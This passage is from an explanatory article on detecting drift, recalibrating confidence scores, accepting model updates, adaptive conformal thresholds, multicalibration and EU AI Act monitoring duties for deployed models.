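Drift tests need no labels, so they can run continuously between audits. CUSUM, a test in SHIFT-JEV, adds up how far each item's value exceeds its usual level and raises an alarm when the total gets too high. The value can be the risk score or a measure of how much the text differs from familiar texts. When every item came from a new subject area or a task with unfamiliar kinds of request, CUSUM with either value detected the change in 97–100% of simulated streams, after an average of 2 to 13 items.

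A change in the mix of right answers was much harder to detect. When one news topic became far more common, tests based on confidence or on the text caught the change in at most 1% of streams. Each article still looked ordinary. A test on the model's own answers caught it in 95% of streams with the smaller model and 99% with the larger, after about 36 items. It compares the number of times each label appears in a window of 50 items with the number expected:

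χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected.

Suppose four news topics are normally equally common, so each should appear an average of 12.5 times in a window of 50. If the counts are 25, 12, 8 and 5, χ² is 18.6. Chance alone would push χ² above 7.8 in a single window only about 5% of the time. A system that tests many windows in a row needs a higher cut-off. Saeed and colleagues set theirs by simulation, aiming for false alarms in at most 5% of unchanged streams, but the actual rates for this test were 6% and 10%. Those streams were short, so a busy service could expect regular false alarms.

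An alarm shows only that something has changed. Accuracy may still be high, as it was on the lopsided news. Even then, a change in the mix of answers can make the scores miscalibrated, as in the spam example in the discussion of Jev, so an alarm is a good reason to do the next audit sooner.

### When recalibration leaves nothing to automate

Recalibration can show that a model's scores are too weak to support any automatic answers. In *Task-Aware Calibration*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) had four open models answer hard factual questions or abstain. Under their scoring rule, answering was worthwhile if the probability of being right was at least 25%, and abstaining on everything scored zero. Before recalibration, the models averaged between −0.20 and −0.07. After the researchers corrected the probabilities using labelled examples, three models abstained on every question, which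 raised their scores to zero. The largest model still answered some questions and scored 0.03.

For those three models, the corrected probability stayed below 25% even for answers with the highest original confidence. With those scores, the best policy was always to abstain. An operator who wanted automatic answers would need a better model or a more informative score.

Temperature scaling made all four models do worse, lowering the first model's score from −0.20 to −0.25. This is probably because a higher temperature can raise a low probability above the 25% threshold. At a temperature of 2, for instance, 20% becomes 33%. Tomov and colleagues also found that expected calibration error poorly predicted how much recalibration improved decisions, so an operator should measure the losses from the decisions directly.

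Recalibration is also possible without labels. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) generated two answers to each calibration question, recorded whether the answers agreed, and adjusted the scores to match the observed rate of agreement. This greatly improved calibration across five tasks and nine models. However, the method's guarantee covers agreement, not correctness, so audits still need real labels.

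### When to accept an update

An operator can also retrain the model on newly labelled data. SHIFT-JEV accepts an update only if it passes two checks. Accuracy on earlier tasks may fall by at most 5 percentage points, and the new version must beat the old one on 80 new test items. The second check counts only the items that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the versions were equally good, each would win about half of these items. The update passes this check if a lead as large as the new version's would arise by chance less than 10% of the time.

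Suppose the new version corrects 12 errors and introduces 6. Accuracy rises by 7.5 points, but if the two versions were equally good, a result at least this favourable would occur 12% of the time by chance, so the system rejects the update.

This rule rejected every update trained on data that had not changed. It accepted every useful update to the smaller model, and these improved accuracy on the new task by 11 to 33 points. But in all three runs, it rejected updates to the larger model that improved accuracy on financial tweets by 2.5 to 7.5 points. Versions that retrained without the rule reached 69–73% accuracy on the tweets, compared with 66% for SHIFT-JEV. Larger test sets would make such gains easier to confirm.

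An updated model needs a new threshold too. Saeed and colleagues certified new thresholds on only 160 items per task. With those thresholds, the smaller model answered 1.2% of the financial tweets and got 40% of those answers wrong. The larger model answered 7.3% and got 27% of those answers wrong.

### Thresholds that adjust over time

Some conformal methods adjust the threshold after every outcome. The best known comes from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. It replaces the fixed error rate α in the conformal formula with a value that changes over time:

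αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel out one miss.

The long-run error rate approaches the target whatever happens to the data. If αₜ falls below zero, the set includes every possible answer and can't miss. If it rises above 1, the set is empty and always misses. Since αₜ can't move far beyond these limits, hits and misses must eventually balance at the target rate. After T items, the gap between the actual and target error rates is at most

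(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

If α₁ = 0.1, the bound is 181/T, which allows a gap of up to 18 percentage points after 1,000 items and 1.8 after 10,000. A larger γ speeds up adaptation but makes set sizes less stable.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices, where it kept set coverage near 90% over two-year periods, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed threshold failed badly. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that the guarantee is weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream. In theory, a system could reach 90% by giving every possible answer for nine items out of ten and an empty set for the tenth.

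Late labels can make the method overshoot. Suppose that after a news event the sets miss 30% of right answers, so each outcome lowers αₜ by 0.001 on average. If labels arrive 200 items late, the method keeps adjusting for old misses after αₜ has reached the right level, and can lower it by another 0.2. If αₜ started at 0.1, the sets would then include every possible answer until newer labels arrive.

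The basic method also needs a label for every item. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) covers a setting closer to a random audit, where each label is available with a fixed probability. In *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization*, Wang, Zhou and Dobriban (2026) choose prediction sets according to the loss from the decisions that follow. On four time-series problems, their method had a lower average loss than the alternatives they tested.

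### Calibration within many overlapping groups

Multicalibration extends calibration to many groups at once, including overlapping ones such as "women", "under 25" and "writes in Arabic". For every group g and every score v, it requires

Pr(Y = 1 | score = v, item in g) = v.

Checking calibration in one set of groups can miss errors in another. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) examined answers about computer security that had confidence scores of 70–80%. Average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so the scores looked well calibrated. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% for the remaining answers.

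A basic multicalibration algorithm searches every combination of group and score for the most harmful mismatch, replaces that score with the observed accuracy, and repeats. It repeats because correcting one group can disturb an overlapping one. Fedorova and colleagues corrected scores by both topic and features of the reasoning, which lowered the Brier score by 4.5–15.0% on four sets of questions compared with correcting by topic alone.

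The largest reported use of multicalibration is at Meta. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company uses the method on hundreds of models, which together make over a million predictions a second. Engineers often struggled to define the groups that needed protection, so MCGrad needs only features such as age and country. It trains decision trees to find combinations of features and scores where the predictions are wrong, corrects those predictions, and repeats the process with the corrected scores. It stops when another round doesn't improve predictions on held-out data.

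In live comparisons, MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. In offline tests on 120 other models, it reduced expected calibration error for 86%, with a median reduction of 54%. For the worst tenth of models, the error rose by at least 7.6%. Tax and colleagues examined some of these models and mostly blamed mistakes in setting up the data, such as training and test sets from different populations. The same mismatch can arise without any mistake when data drift after launch, and the researchers warn that MCGrad can then make predictions worse.

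These are Meta's own results, and the published totals do not show whether calibration improved for Palestinian Arabic or any other dialect. MCGrad handles only yes-or-no predictions, and the researchers did not test it directly on text. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to language models that compare pairs of answers, and looks for groups in a numerical representation of the text. Multicalibration also does not equalise coverage between groups.

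### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act will make some of this monitoring compulsory for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and education. Providers will have to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state it in the instructions, and collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. The system's design must let people understand its limits, override its output and stay alert to relying on it too much. Organisations that use such systems will have to monitor them, report serious problems and assign competent people to oversee them.

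An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Act sets no general maximum error rate or audit size, and its list of high-risk uses doesn't include moderating social media posts.
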